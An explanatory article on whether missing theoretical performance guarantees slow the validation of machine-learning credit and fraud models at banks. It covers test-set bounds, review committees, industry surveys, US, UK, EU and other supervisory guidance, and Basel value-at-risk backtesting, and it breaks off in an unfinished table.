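# Performance guarantees and the review of machine-learning models in finance

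## What a performance guarantee is and how a bank reviews a model

Banks and insurers use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and which payments look fraudulent. A wrong or misused model can seriously harm a firm, so firms keep policies and checks to limit the harm, a practice called model risk management. Validators, who work in the firm but independently of the developers, do much of this work by judging whether a model is fit for its use. They developed their habits reviewing fairly simple equations. Machine-learning models, which learn patterns from data without anyone writing the rules, usually reach validators without a proof of how well they will perform or an agreed test of whether they are ethical.

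Kurshan, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote in *On the Current and Emerging Challenges of Developing Fair and Ethical AI* that model governance is difficult and slow where AI ethics is concerned, partly because firms lack clear ethics guidelines and "theoretical guarantees" of how well AI will perform. Governance here means the process of approving a model and overseeing it afterwards. The four of them came from Columbia University, the University of Alabama, J.P. Morgan and the company Parity, and they wrote from the viewpoint of the teams that build models and have to get them through review.

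This is an observation by practitioners. The paper doesn't time reviews or compare models with and without guarantees, and its stated aim is to start a conversation across the industry. The same passage also lists overstretched review groups and a process designed for older models, such as capital analysis, as causes, so missing guarantees are one cause among several. The sentence about guarantees is specifically about governance "for AI ethics", and it doesn't define "theoretical guarantees". The phrase could mean at least three things, one of which a bank can already have for any classifier.

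### The five parts of a guarantee

A hypothetical lender received 100,000 loan applications and approved 60,000. Of the approved loans, 2,400 (4%) defaulted within 12 months. The other 40,000 applicants never got a loan, so nobody knows how many would have repaid. The lender's developers have now built a gradient-boosted model to predict each applicant's probability of default. The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A validator has to judge the model.

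Suppose the developers report that the model is 95% accurate. That sounds respectable until the validator notices that a rule predicting "no default" for everybody is right on 57,600 of the 60,000 approved loans, or 96%. A useful guarantee has to be more specific. It is a statement that a model's error, or another measured quantity, stays within a limit, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions:

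> With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on population P is at most ε, provided A holds.

The statement has five parts: the quantity (here the error), the limit ε, the population P, the confidence level 1 − δ and the assumptions A. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) uses nearly the same sentence to describe a typical result about a classifier's future error rate.

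The "no default" rule shows why a guarantee should specify which quantity it covers. The rule is wrong in only 4% of cases, yet it misses all 2,400 defaulters. A lender that uses the predictions to set interest rates may care more about calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

A guarantee needs a limit ε on the model's error rate for loans the lender has yet to make, so that later results can contradict it. "The model performs well" sets no such limit, and neither does a test result on its own. If the model gets 3.5% of a test sample wrong, that figure describes only the sample.

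A guarantee should state the population it covers, which is easy to leave out because it seems obvious. A lender has outcomes only for people it approved. If the new model would accept some applicants the old one rejected, an error limit based on approved loans does not cover them, and they may be the people for whom the lender wanted a better model.

The confidence level accounts for luck in the sample. It describes how often the procedure for computing limits gives a true one, but not whether any particular limit is true. A bank that computes limits for 200 models at 95% confidence should be prepared for about ten of the limits to be false, without knowing which. Without the confidence level, "at most 5%" sounds certain, and a finite sample can't provide certainty.

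Langford points to a single assumption that nobody can verify: that the examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Every result in the tutorial depends on it. Loans can violate this assumption because many borrowers in one town may default together when a factory closes, and a recession has the same effect on a larger scale. *Towards Self-Regulating AI* (Kurshan, Shen and Chen, 2020) reported that most AI models at financial firms had serious accuracy and reliability problems during the pandemic. A validator who has the assumptions in writing can watch for signs that they no longer hold.

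### Three kinds of guarantee

The easiest kind of guarantee to obtain comes from test data. The validator sets aside loans that the developers never used, counts the model's mistakes on them and computes an upper limit on its true error, called a test-set bound. Langford describes this as a game in which a "Learner" commits to a classifier without knowing the test examples, and a "Verifier" then draws the examples and computes the bound. Developers and validators already have roughly these roles. The bound holds for every classifier because the calculation requires only a count of right and wrong answers, so machine-learning models do have guarantees in this sense.

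Theorems about a learning method are more ambitious. They limit the error of whatever model the method will produce, before anyone has tested it. A recent example concerns AdaBoost, an early boosting algorithm that fits simple rules one after another, puts more weight each time on the examples it has so far got wrong, and lets the rules vote. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the resulting classifier's error is at most a constant times

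> d·ln(nγ²/d) / (nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n,

where n is the number of training examples, d measures how rich the class of simple rules is (its VC-dimension), and γ is the edge over coin-flipping that each rule must have. A lower bound from earlier work has the same form, so over a wide range of cases a better analysis could improve only the constant.

For the lender's n = 60,000, with 95% confidence and illustrative values of d = 10 and γ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 0.18. The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, but the proof has a factor of ten, so the bound on the error rate is 180%, which rules out nothing. The assumption about γ is a worse problem, because the edge has to exist under every possible reweighting of the training data. Suppose two applicants have identical records and only one of them defaults. If each gets half the weight, any rule is right exactly half the time, so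 there is no edge. Even where no two records match, luck in who loses a job keeps γ small, which inflates the bound. The theorem also doesn't cover the lender's model, which uses gradient boosting, a related but different algorithm from AdaBoost.

A third approach is *formal verification*, in which a program proves that the finished model has a given property by searching for a counterexample and establishing that none exists. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies this to a model of 100 trees that predicts whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The goal was to prove that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk. Checking the whole model at once took 480 seconds. But a sum of functions that never decrease also never decreases, so it is enough to check each tree separately, and each of the 100 checks finished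 in under a second.

The lender could ask for a similar proof that more debt never lowers the predicted risk of default. Such a proof needs no δ because it involves no sampling, and its population is every input within the stated ranges. But the guaranteed quantity does not measure accuracy, so a model that assigns every applicant a 50% chance of default would satisfy the property despite being useless for telling applicants apart.

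### Did the older models have guarantees?

The 2021 complaint suggests a contrast with traditional models that came with better assurances. In consumer lending the traditional model is logistic regression, which became the industry default by the 1990s and has kept that place in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). It assumes that the log-odds of default, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are a weighted sum of the applicant's characteristics:

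> ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ.

Software estimates each coefficient β and reports its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. The estimate plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% interval. For large samples, this interval is an approximate guarantee with all five parts, provided the log-odds have this form.

A model can have a highly significant coefficient and still predict badly. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) works through an example from the statistician David Freedman. A single characteristic x runs from 0 to 10, and the true log-odds are 0.5x² − 3x. The true probability starts at 50%, falls to about 1% at x = 3, climbs back to 50% at x = 6 and ends near certainty. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression to 100 simulated cases gives a slope of 1.11 with a standard error of 0.22 and a p-value below one in a million.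 Despite these strong statistics, the fitted equation puts the probability at x = 0 at roughly 0.1% instead of 50%, and it has risk rising between 0 and 3, where risk in fact falls.

Statisticians have a partial repair, the "robust" standard error, which allows for a wrong model when measuring uncertainty. In Freedman's example it is 0.40, nearly twice the usual figure, so the interval for the slope widens from 0.68–1.54 to 0.33–1.89. But no single slope describes a curve that goes down and then up. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) restates Freedman's objection that robust errors leave open whether the estimated number means anything. Freedman's *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012) also grants that the usual standard errors are nearly correct when the model is, so somebody has to check whether the model is nearly correct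 before relying on them.

General theory does not favour the older model either. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) includes a test on about 100,000 news items, which the models had to classify by topic. The paper's bound, which needs no separate test data, put the error of logistic regression at no more than 81% and that of XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting, at no more than 79%. These limits were about equally loose, since the two models' error rates on held-out items were 2.5% and 2.6%.

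Logistic regression has a short table of coefficients that a reviewer can read. If the weight on unpaid debts has the wrong sign, the validator can quickly see it. A boosted model combines hundreds of trees and has no such table. Lenders accept this because boosted models and other ensembles often predict better. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* cites a benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, which is the chance, on a scale of 0 to 100, that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

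Kurshan and colleagues also emphasized readability when they explained in 2020 why reviewers struggle with AI. They wrote that a traditional model's outputs depend clearly on its parameters and variables, which makes reviewing those parameters effective. Readability is a real advantage, but it is different from a proven error limit, and the 2021 sentence probably conflates the two.

### How a review runs

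Procedures vary a good deal between firms. The 2020 paper by Kurshan and colleagues describes the common stages under the 2011 US guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance, but the main stages remain recognisable.

The model risk group at the invented lender begins by rating the model's risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which came with the 2026 letter, bases a model's materiality on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on the output. A model that scores all 100,000 applications will get a high rating, so it will also get a deeper validation and more frequent checks later. A model that forecasts call-centre traffic might need little more than an entry in the inventory.

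Validation starts with the developers, who test their own model and document their choices. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, consider these checks essential, provided that independent reviewers then examine them critically. The validator assesses conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and data suit the model's purpose. For the lender, this includes checking whether income is missing for some borrowers or any credit score lies outside the possible range. The validator also verifies the code, the choice of variables and the data sources. Outcomes analysis then compares the model's outputs with what later happened, in this case predicted defaults with the 2,400 real ones. Only loans at least 12 months old can be included. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) similarly describes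 validators' daily routine as reconciling specifications with implementations, testing the model at its boundaries and writing up findings.

A test-set bound would fit into outcomes analysis, and a proof of behaviour would support the judgement on conceptual soundness. Neither replaces the rest of the review. For example, an error limit does not show that a lender is about to use a model built for car loans on mortgages.

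The findings then go to committees. According to Kurshan and colleagues, these committees include model developers, deployment staff, model risk management, audit, the business line, legal and compliance, and a committee may send the model on to a subcommittee, such as one on fair lending. Each review requires a final, locked version of the model. If a committee asks for a significant change, the developers make it, lock the new version and start the process again. The 2020 paper describes an "open-ended burden of proof" on developers, who have to justify every parameter, feature and technique, and compliance may still be unclear after many rounds. The 2021 claim is most plausible here, because a committee that had agreed in advance on a quantity and a limit would know when to stop asking questions, at least about performance.

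The lender's model risk committee decides whether to approve a model and can attach conditions, such as a cap on loan size. A bank generally validates a model before first using it, but the Federal Reserve guidance allows earlier use in urgent cases, with closer monitoring or limits on how the model is used.

After launch, the developers collect performance figures and report them to the committees every quarter, half-year or year, depending on the model's risk rating. Internal audit, where it takes part, judges whether the whole process is rigorous and generally does not repeat the validation. The lender has to wait 12 months to see whether a loan it approves on launch day defaults, so the first three quarterly reports can cover who is applying and what the model predicts for them, but not the 12-month default rate.

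## Why reviews take months, and how much missing guarantees explain

Under financial firms' own guidelines, reviewing an AI model should usually take weeks or months. But the whole process often takes "close to a year or longer", according to a 2020 paper by Kurshan and colleagues that lists 21 problems with how the industry governs AI.

A wait that long makes the model worse because its training data gets older. The hypothetical lender's developers needed 12 months to see which loans defaulted, so the newest loans in their training data were a year old when they locked the model for review. If the review takes another year, the model will score its first real applicants using data on loans made at least two years earlier. Fraud models become outdated faster because, according to the 2020 paper, fraudsters on person-to-person payment services can change tactics within days.

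The paper also explains why restarts are common. Committees mostly look at finished models, partly because backlogged risk teams have no time to comment earlier. A flaw that a validator could have pointed out at the design stage is therefore found only when fixing it means a restart. Sometimes one committee's recommendations conflict with another's.

All of this is practitioners' experience. Kurshan and colleagues, who looked at governance from the developers' side, give no source for the one-year figure and don't say how many reviews it reflects. They attribute the length of reviews to complicated procedures and a lack of automation. They list the open-ended burden of proof on developers separately, as the last item, and don't estimate how much time it adds.

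Published averages are shorter. McKinsey's *Model risk management 2.0 evolves to address continued uncertainty of risk-related events*, an article from the early 2020s, puts the first validation of a top-risk model at 20 weeks on average in Europe and 12 weeks in the United States. For the lowest of three risk tiers, the averages are nine and four weeks. The consultancy drew on a survey and on roundtables with risk managers, but the main text doesn't give the number of banks that supplied the times. The whole process could still take a year, because these figures cover only validation, not the committees that follow it.

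The averages also suggest that much of the delay has little to do with machine learning. Banks in the same article typically had between 10 and 70 AI models, and a large bank can have hundreds of models in total, so most of the validations behind the averages were probably of traditional models. Three to five months would then be roughly normal for any high-risk model. Missing theorems also can't explain why European banks take eight weeks longer, since the same learning theory applies in Europe and North America.

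Validation is also only part of the wait. McKinsey's *Scaling analytics across financial services* reports a 2022 survey of model risk executives at 27 North American banks, which found that a model can take 15 to 18 months to go through its life cycle, from first idea to monitoring. Validation and approval make up one of six stages, and the article doesn't give the length of each. If validating a top-risk model took these banks the US average of 12 weeks, it would account for less than a fifth of the total.

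### Reviews without a stopping point

Missing guarantees could still lengthen a review. Suppose the lender's committee has to decide whether the default model is "good enough", but nobody has defined the phrase. The model has 300 trees, and a committee member asks why it doesn't have 500. The developers run the comparison and find that 500 trees rank applicants slightly better but give slightly worse calibration. The committee never decided which matters more, so it can't use the result to choose between the two versions, and a member asks for another comparison with 400 trees.

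The number of trees is one of many design choices. With ten choices and three reasonable options for each, the developers could have built 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different models. They can't show that theirs beats all the others, and at least one of the others probably does better on some measure. A reviewer who approves the model may later be held responsible for not having asked a particular question, so asking one more always looks prudent.

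Suppose that every committee had agreed beforehand on a claim and a limit. For example, when the model ranks loans that the developers never used, the riskiest fifth must contain at least half of the defaulters, with 95% confidence. The developers would no longer have to defend the 300 trees separately, because the model would either meet the limit or miss it. Questions about predictive performance would end, though reviewers would still have others, such as whether the lender can explain a refusal to an applicant.

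The time this saves depends heavily on how the firm organises its committees. Imagine that k committees review the model one after another, that each approves it with probability q, and that any objection sends a revised version back to the first committee. If the decisions are independent, the expected number of committee reviews is

> (1/qᵏ − 1) / (1 − q).

Suppose there are five committees and each review takes three weeks. At q = 0.9, the model needs 6.9 reviews on average, or 21 weeks. At q = 0.7, it needs 16.5 reviews, or almost 50 weeks. If clear criteria raised each committee's approval rate from 70% to 90%, the process would therefore be about 29 weeks shorter. With a single committee, the same improvement would save one week. These numbers are invented, and real committees are probably easier to satisfy the second time they see a model. But the example shows that missing criteria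 don't account for a fixed share of the delay, because restarts and additional committees multiply their effect.

Even with a theorem, reviewers would still need to agree on when to stop. The lender's validator can already compute a test-set bound for the model, but if nobody has set a tolerable limit, the committee can still ask whether a different model would have a lower bound. A firm can agree on a passing standard without a theorem. Kurshan and colleagues point out that traditional models such as capital analysis rely on industry-wide stress tests, while most AI models in finance had no such standard test. A stress test doesn't guarantee much about future error, but with one in place, reviewers know what a model has to pass. The lack of an agreed test therefore seems a more likely cause of delay than the lack of a theorem.

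### What people inside banks report

In *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* (2020), Haakman, Cruz and colleagues looked for such problems at ING, a global bank based in Europe where some of them also worked. They interviewed 17 people, including seven data scientists and two model risk specialists. Each interview took about an hour and covered a recent machine-learning project from start to finish. They found participants through a research team at the bank and through recommendations, checked the answers against internal documents, and stopped interviewing once three participants in a row had added nothing new.

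People in six of the 16 interviews, including the joint one with the model risk specialists, said they found it hard to identify the right performance measures and to convince others of their choice. The right measures depended so much on the problem that the bank struggled to set common validation standards. One data scientist who worked on financial crime said it was difficult to define how many errors were acceptable.

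This fits the mechanism well, but it can't show how large the effect is. Haakman and colleagues didn't time any reviews, and they warn that the number of people who made a point has no quantitative meaning. They also report that reviews were slower because ING's risk assessors initially lacked the machine-learning expertise to judge the models with confidence. A threshold would help such assessors only if they could check that the developers had tested against it properly.

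Survey evidence that banks lack a standard for judging a model's performance is strongest for financial crime models. For *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025), Deloitte surveyed 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa between July and September 2025. Roughly 42 of them had financial crime models, such as those that flag suspicious payments. Of these banks, 57% named difficulty in measuring performance as a significant problem in validating the models, and 45% named a lack of industry standards or benchmarks. Fewer named complexity (26%) or a lack of specialist expertise (17%).

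This pattern makes sense because a bank rarely learns whether a payment it let through was money laundering, so it can't count the model's misses. A lender at least learns which of its approved loans defaulted. The banks in Deloitte's survey gave different answers about AI models in general. Of those that use AI, 36% chose complexity and interpretability as their main validation challenge, and 14% chose inadequate validation methods. Deloitte asked about difficulties, not delays, so a bank could have chosen "complexity" for a review that finished on time.

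The Risk Management Association (RMA), a US industry body, has asked similar questions. Its *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) reports answers that 53 firms gave from September 2022. The most common challenge in validating machine-learning models was explainability, at 69%, followed by "theory and conceptual soundness", fairness and interpretability, each at 53%. The theory category is probably the closest match in any of these surveys to the "theoretical guarantees" of the 2021 complaint, although it also covers whether a model's design makes sense. RMA (2024) later asked 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at banks based in North America, whether AI tools differ from classic models in validation, and 61% said no. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI models are slow to review because they lack assurances that older models have.

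### Other reasons for delay

Banks may have too few validators. In the 2024 survey, banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models and wanted 18 more. If they need all 18 to keep up with incoming work, the queue grows by about eight weeks' work every year. The real shortage may be smaller, though, because risk leaders have an interest in asking for bigger teams and an ideal team may be larger than a sufficient one. RMA's successor surveyed the industry again shortly before the new US guidance came out in April 2026, and banks of all sizes still reported shortages (ProSight, 2026). In that survey, 69% of respondents saw cost as a barrier to expanding validation and 55% cited talent, but the summary doesn't give the number of respondents. Neither survey reports how long reviews take.

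*Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), a study of 44 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, found similar pressure, with model risk managers taking on more AI work without more resources. In a companion article, *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks complain about spending scarce resources validating models of limited importance. They could relieve that pressure by reviewing minor models less often, without new guarantees for the others. These findings concern workload, which delays the start of reviews. But open-ended reviews also take up validators' time, so a lack of thresholds may contribute to the staff shortage.

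Of the possible causes of delay, poor paperwork has the most direct evidence, because one survey asked specifically about delays. In 2017, McKinsey's *The evolution of model risk management* reported that 76% of the leading institutions it surveyed considered incomplete or poor-quality submissions the largest barrier to their validation timelines. Some submissions lacked the data or a monitoring plan, and a performance guarantee would not have supplied either. KPMG's *Modern strategies for a bold new era of Model Risk Management* (2021) cites a 2020 survey of 48 banks in 16 countries, in which 75% of the banks named weak documentation as the most common validation finding, ahead of poor performance. An IT manager at ING estimated that people spent 70% of their time on documents to show that their code was compliant.

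Poor documentation and missing thresholds overlap more than the percentages suggest. A file without data is plainly incomplete, but one that doesn't explain why the model has 300 trees is incomplete only if somebody decides that the number needs explaining. The surveys count both as poor documentation, so part of the 76% could reflect reviewers who never settled what they wanted to see.

Vendors' secrecy slows the review of models that a bank buys. In ProSight's survey, 88% of respondents said their institutions outsource some part of the model life cycle, but only 2% said vendors do very well or extremely well at describing the hidden components of their models. Secrecy can't explain a long review of the lender's model, because the lender's own developers built it. For bought models, a test-set bound may be especially useful, because the validator can compute it without knowing how the model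 works. In RMA's 2024 survey, about 65% of respondents already worked around the secrecy with cruder methods, such as comparing the vendor's model with another one, monitoring it more closely or restricting its use.

Legal uncertainty adds further rounds of review. Kurshan and colleagues list five US statutes that may apply to a credit model, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and different authorities enforce them. They also cite a World Economic Forum survey in which up to 67% of financial institutions in the US and EU considered regulatory complexity and uncertainty a concern. More recently, McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reported that 40% of the banks it covered named regulatory complexity and compliance as a top challenge for the next 12 months. Lawyers cannot tell from an error limit whether a lender may lawfully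 use a model, so a performance guarantee would do little to shorten this part of the delay, though an agreed fairness test might do more.

The remaining explanation is manual work, which the 2020 paper itself emphasizes. McKinsey says that automation can cut validation time by 30% to 50%, but it earns fees by helping banks reorganize, and its article doesn't show the measurements behind the range. In Deloitte's survey, by contrast, only 26% of banks said automation had significantly improved the efficiency of validation, while 38% reported a slight improvement and 36% saw no effect. Deloitte sells advice too, but its result is somewhat more believable because it would make automation harder to sell. However, many of these banks had automated only a few tasks, so the survey doesn't rule out larger savings.

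### Measuring the effect

None of these surveys compares reviews that had an agreed threshold with reviews that didn't. A bank could make the comparison by taking models of similar type and risk, choosing half at random, and having every committee sign a written claim and limit for those models before the review begins. The bank would record the time to a decision, validators' hours and the number of restarts for both halves. It should separate waiting from working time, because a staff shortage mainly lengthens the queue, whereas open-ended questioning adds work.

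To test the 2021 complaint itself, the bank would also have to vary whether reviewers receive a guarantee. Some committees would get a test-set bound but no agreed limit, some would get an agreed limit but only an ordinary test result, some would get both, and some neither. If reviews were faster with the limit alone but not with the bound alone, the delay would come from the lack of an agreed limit.

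Detecting a saving in review time would require many models but may be feasible. If review times have a standard deviation of eight weeks, a simple two-group comparison needs about 63 models per group for an 80% chance of detecting a four-week saving at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an eight-week saving takes about 16 per group. The large banks in Deloitte's survey have 365 models on average, and banks in the survey validate 39% of their models each year, which would mean about 140 validations a year at a large bank. Few of those would be first reviews of machine-learning models, so several banks would probably have to pool their results.

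Existing records could give a quicker, rougher answer. In RMA's 2022 survey, 65% of firms used software to manage at least part of the model life cycle, and such systems may already hold the dates on which reviews began and ended. The better comparison would be between similar models at one bank before and after it introduced thresholds, provided nothing else about its reviews changed at the same time. Comparing firms that set thresholds with firms that don't would mislead, because a firm organised enough to set them may be faster for other reasons.

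Any such study would also have to follow the models after approval, because a committee with a lenient threshold could finish in a week and approve a model that fails in its first year. The lender would therefore have to wait another 12 months before counting a shorter review as an improvement.

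## What supervisors ask for, and where they set a number

Supervisors, the public authorities that examine financial firms, mostly let banks set their own pass marks for credit models, which leaves committees with more to argue about. Supervisors expect tests and documentation, but none of the main rulebooks requires a theorem about a model's future error. For models of trading losses, however, supervisors set a numerical test, and anyone can calculate how often it gives the wrong answer.

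### The United States moves away from theory

For 15 years US banks worked from *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies wanted "sound design, theory, and logic underlying the model". In the longer text attached to the SR 11-7 letter, they added that published research and sound industry practice should generally support the theory. They also asked developers for documented evidence supporting "all model choices", including specific calculations.

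A credit model could probably meet the expectation for "theory" with an economic reason why debt raises the risk of default and a statistical reason why logistic regression suits yes-or-no outcomes. The word did not mean a proof that limits the error. The agencies also wrote that statistical tests often can't clearly reject a false hypothesis or accept a true one, and that model risk remains even after robust validation.

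A boosted model only partly meets this expectation. Plenty of published research supports boosting in general, but the hypothetical lender cannot cite any theory for using 300 trees instead of 500. A committee that took "all model choices" literally could ask for evidence on the number of trees and every other choice the developers made. That phrase may well be one source of the open-ended burden of proof that Kurshan and colleagues described in 2020.

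The 2011 letter also said that a bank should adjust, recalibrate or rebuild a model if its results consistently fell outside the bank's "predetermined thresholds of acceptability". "Predetermined" implies that the bank chose a limit before seeing the results, which the committee arguing about 300 trees had failed to do. But the agencies gave no figure and no method for choosing one.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with SR 26-2. They now write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction "may be important for some models", but that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. The passages on development and validation no longer mention published research. The agencies also dropped the expectation that banks review every model at least once a year, and now let the timing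 depend on the model.

For the lender, this makes a comparison with its existing model more useful as evidence. Suppose the validator tests the old logistic regression and the new boosted model on the same held-out loans and gets an AUC of 74 for the old model and 78 for the new one. That result would help the committee decide whether to switch more than a survey of boosting theory would. But both models were trained only on approved borrowers, so the comparison won't reveal errors they share about the applicants the lender used to reject. The 2011 guidance warned that agreement with a benchmark can give a bank false comfort.

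SR 26-2 still leaves banks to set their own thresholds, and the guidance now has much less force. The agencies say it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. So a lender without a written threshold does not break a rule, but it may face action if it suffers large losses because nobody was checking its models. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and for smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models.

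SR 26-2 covers the lender's boosted model but excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks through other software. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing to include. The notice that accompanied the change, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that the agencies would request information on how banks use AI. The request was still only planned in July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

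The same notice withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and its handbook booklet on model risk. An OCC examiner visiting the lender therefore has less written material about credit scores than before, although discrimination law still applies to the scores. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have given their examiners more material. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

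The complaint about missing theoretical guarantees is therefore weaker in the United States than it was when Kurshan and colleagues made it. A reviewer who delays a boosted model for lack of theory can no longer easily cite the federal guidance as the reason. It is less clear whether reviews will get shorter, because a committee without a limit can still ask for one more benchmark.

### Britain, the euro area and elsewhere

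British supervisors don't set a figure either, but they are more specific about who must set one. *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), published in 2023 by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has applied since 17 May 2024. The authority expects a bank's policies to include measures of performance, "the thresholds for acceptable model performance" and criteria for deciding whether to recalibrate or rebuild a model that misses them. The board approves how much poor performance the bank will tolerate, and each model has a named owner who must make sure it is monitored against that standard.

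Developers also need clear tests for judging a model and for choosing between candidates. A footnote describes design objectives as performance targets, such as a rating system's discriminatory power, which is how well it separates risky borrowers from safe ones. A bank that did all this would have settled the argument about the number of trees in advance. If its target were ranking, it would choose 500 trees, unless calibration then fell below the agreed threshold.

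A bank can exploit this by choosing a threshold that almost any model would pass. Board approval makes a lenient threshold harder to defend later, but doesn't prevent it. The British text on theory resembles the old American one, but allows an alternative to published research. Such research should support the modelling technique "where available", and otherwise generally accepted industry practice should support it where appropriate.

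SS1/23 covers firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, whatever technology those models use. It does not cover insurers. In April 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) added a sentence clarifying that SS1/23's expectations are not conditions for getting that permission.

Banks in the euro area need permission from the European Central Bank (ECB) before they calculate capital requirements with their own models, and the ECB can refuse it. The ECB (2026) explains how it decides in its guide to internal models, which includes a section on machine learning. The ECB has said the aim is to make sure that such models are adequately explainable and that "their performance justifies their complexity". Logistic regression does not count as machine learning for this purpose, so these expectations apply to a boosted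 model but not to a traditional logistic regression.

The ECB expects validators to check how much the results depend on factors such as the modelling approach, the settings chosen before training (for example, the number of trees) and the randomness of training. The lender could test the effect of randomness by training its model ten times with different random seeds. If an applicant's predicted risk is 3% in one run and 6% in another, the applicant's interest rate depends partly on the seed, even if average accuracy is the same in every run.

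Validators should also pay particular attention to performance on data the developers did not use, including data from a different period. The lender, for example, could train its model on one year's loans and test it on the next year's. If a bank uses software to explain the model's outputs, validators must also examine that software at least once a year.

The section gives no figure for how much better a complex model has to be. If the boosted model beats logistic regression by four points of AUC, the bank will probably argue that this is enough, but the ECB may disagree if the gain is only half a point. Between those, the two sides have to use their judgement. The burden is at least on the bank to justify the more complex model, which is stricter than the current American position.

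The ECB's guide doesn't directly cover a model that only decides who gets a loan. But under European law, banks that calculate capital from internal ratings are also supposed to use those ratings in lending. The ECB notes that the EU's AI Act could therefore affect capital models.

The AI Act treats systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and requires its provider to declare the accuracy level and the relevant measures in the instructions for use. This comes close to requiring a number, but the provider picks it. A provider that chose plain accuracy could truthfully declare 96% accuracy on the invented lender's loans for a model that never predicts default. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties began on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission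 proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring, so a European lender should confirm which date is in force.

Canada's guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks and explicitly includes AI models. The Monetary Authority of Singapore opened a consultation on AI risk guidelines in November 2025, and its draft includes the generative and agentic systems that the US agencies left out. Both supervisors expect firms to keep an inventory, rate each item's risk and test the riskier items more thoroughly, but neither sets a maximum error rate.

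| Text | Theorem on error | Test | Passing mark | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 | No | Expected | Set by the bank in advance | Expected for all model choices |
| US guidance, 2026 | No | Good practice, not enforceable | Set by the bank | Good practice, not enforceable |
| UK, SS1/23 | No | Expected | Set by the bank, with board approval of its risk appetite | Expected |
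| ECB guide, machine-learning section | No | Expected, including on data from another period | No figure; performance must justify complexity | Expected |
| Canada, E-23 | No | Expected | Set by the firm | Expected |
| Singapore, 2025 draft | No | Expected | Set by the firm | Expected |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No | Needed to declare accuracy | "Appropriate" level, declared by the provider | Required |

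### A test with known error rates

Banks that trade securities estimate every day how much they could lose by the next day. The usual estimate is value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A breach is a day when the bank loses more than the estimate, such as $12 million when the model estimated $10 million. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of supervisors and central banks, sets standards that national authorities then adopt. Under its *Internal models approach*, banks count their breaches over 12 months, or 250 trading days.

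The Committee requires a bank to compare each estimate with both its actual result and the result it would have had if its positions had not changed since the end of the previous day. The bank counts breaches separately for each and reports the higher count. A day on which the bank can't produce one of these figures counts as a breach, so it can't lower its count by losing data.

The error rates follow from the binomial distribution. If every day has the same chance q of a breach, independently of the others, the probability of exactly k breaches is

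> P(k) = C(250, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. A correct model has q = 0.01. It gets through the year without any breach with probability 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%, and adding the probabilities for one, two, three and four breaches brings the total to 89.2%. The remaining 10.8% is the chance that a correct model has five or more breaches.

A model with a true coverage of 97%, meaning that the loss stays within its estimate on 97% of days, averages 7.5 breaches a year. That is three times as many as it should have, but it still has four or fewer in 12.8% of years. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives both figures, 10.8% and 12.8%, for a cut-off of five breaches.

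A model with 98% coverage is harder to catch. It has twice the intended number of breaches, yet it stays below five in 43.9% of years. Moving the cut-off only trades one error for the other. At seven breaches, supervisors would wrongly reject a correct model just 1.4% of the time, but they would accept the 97% model 37.5% of the time. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off keeps both errors low and divided the results into three zones instead. Its probabilities give these chances of landing in each:

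| True coverage | Average breaches a year | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
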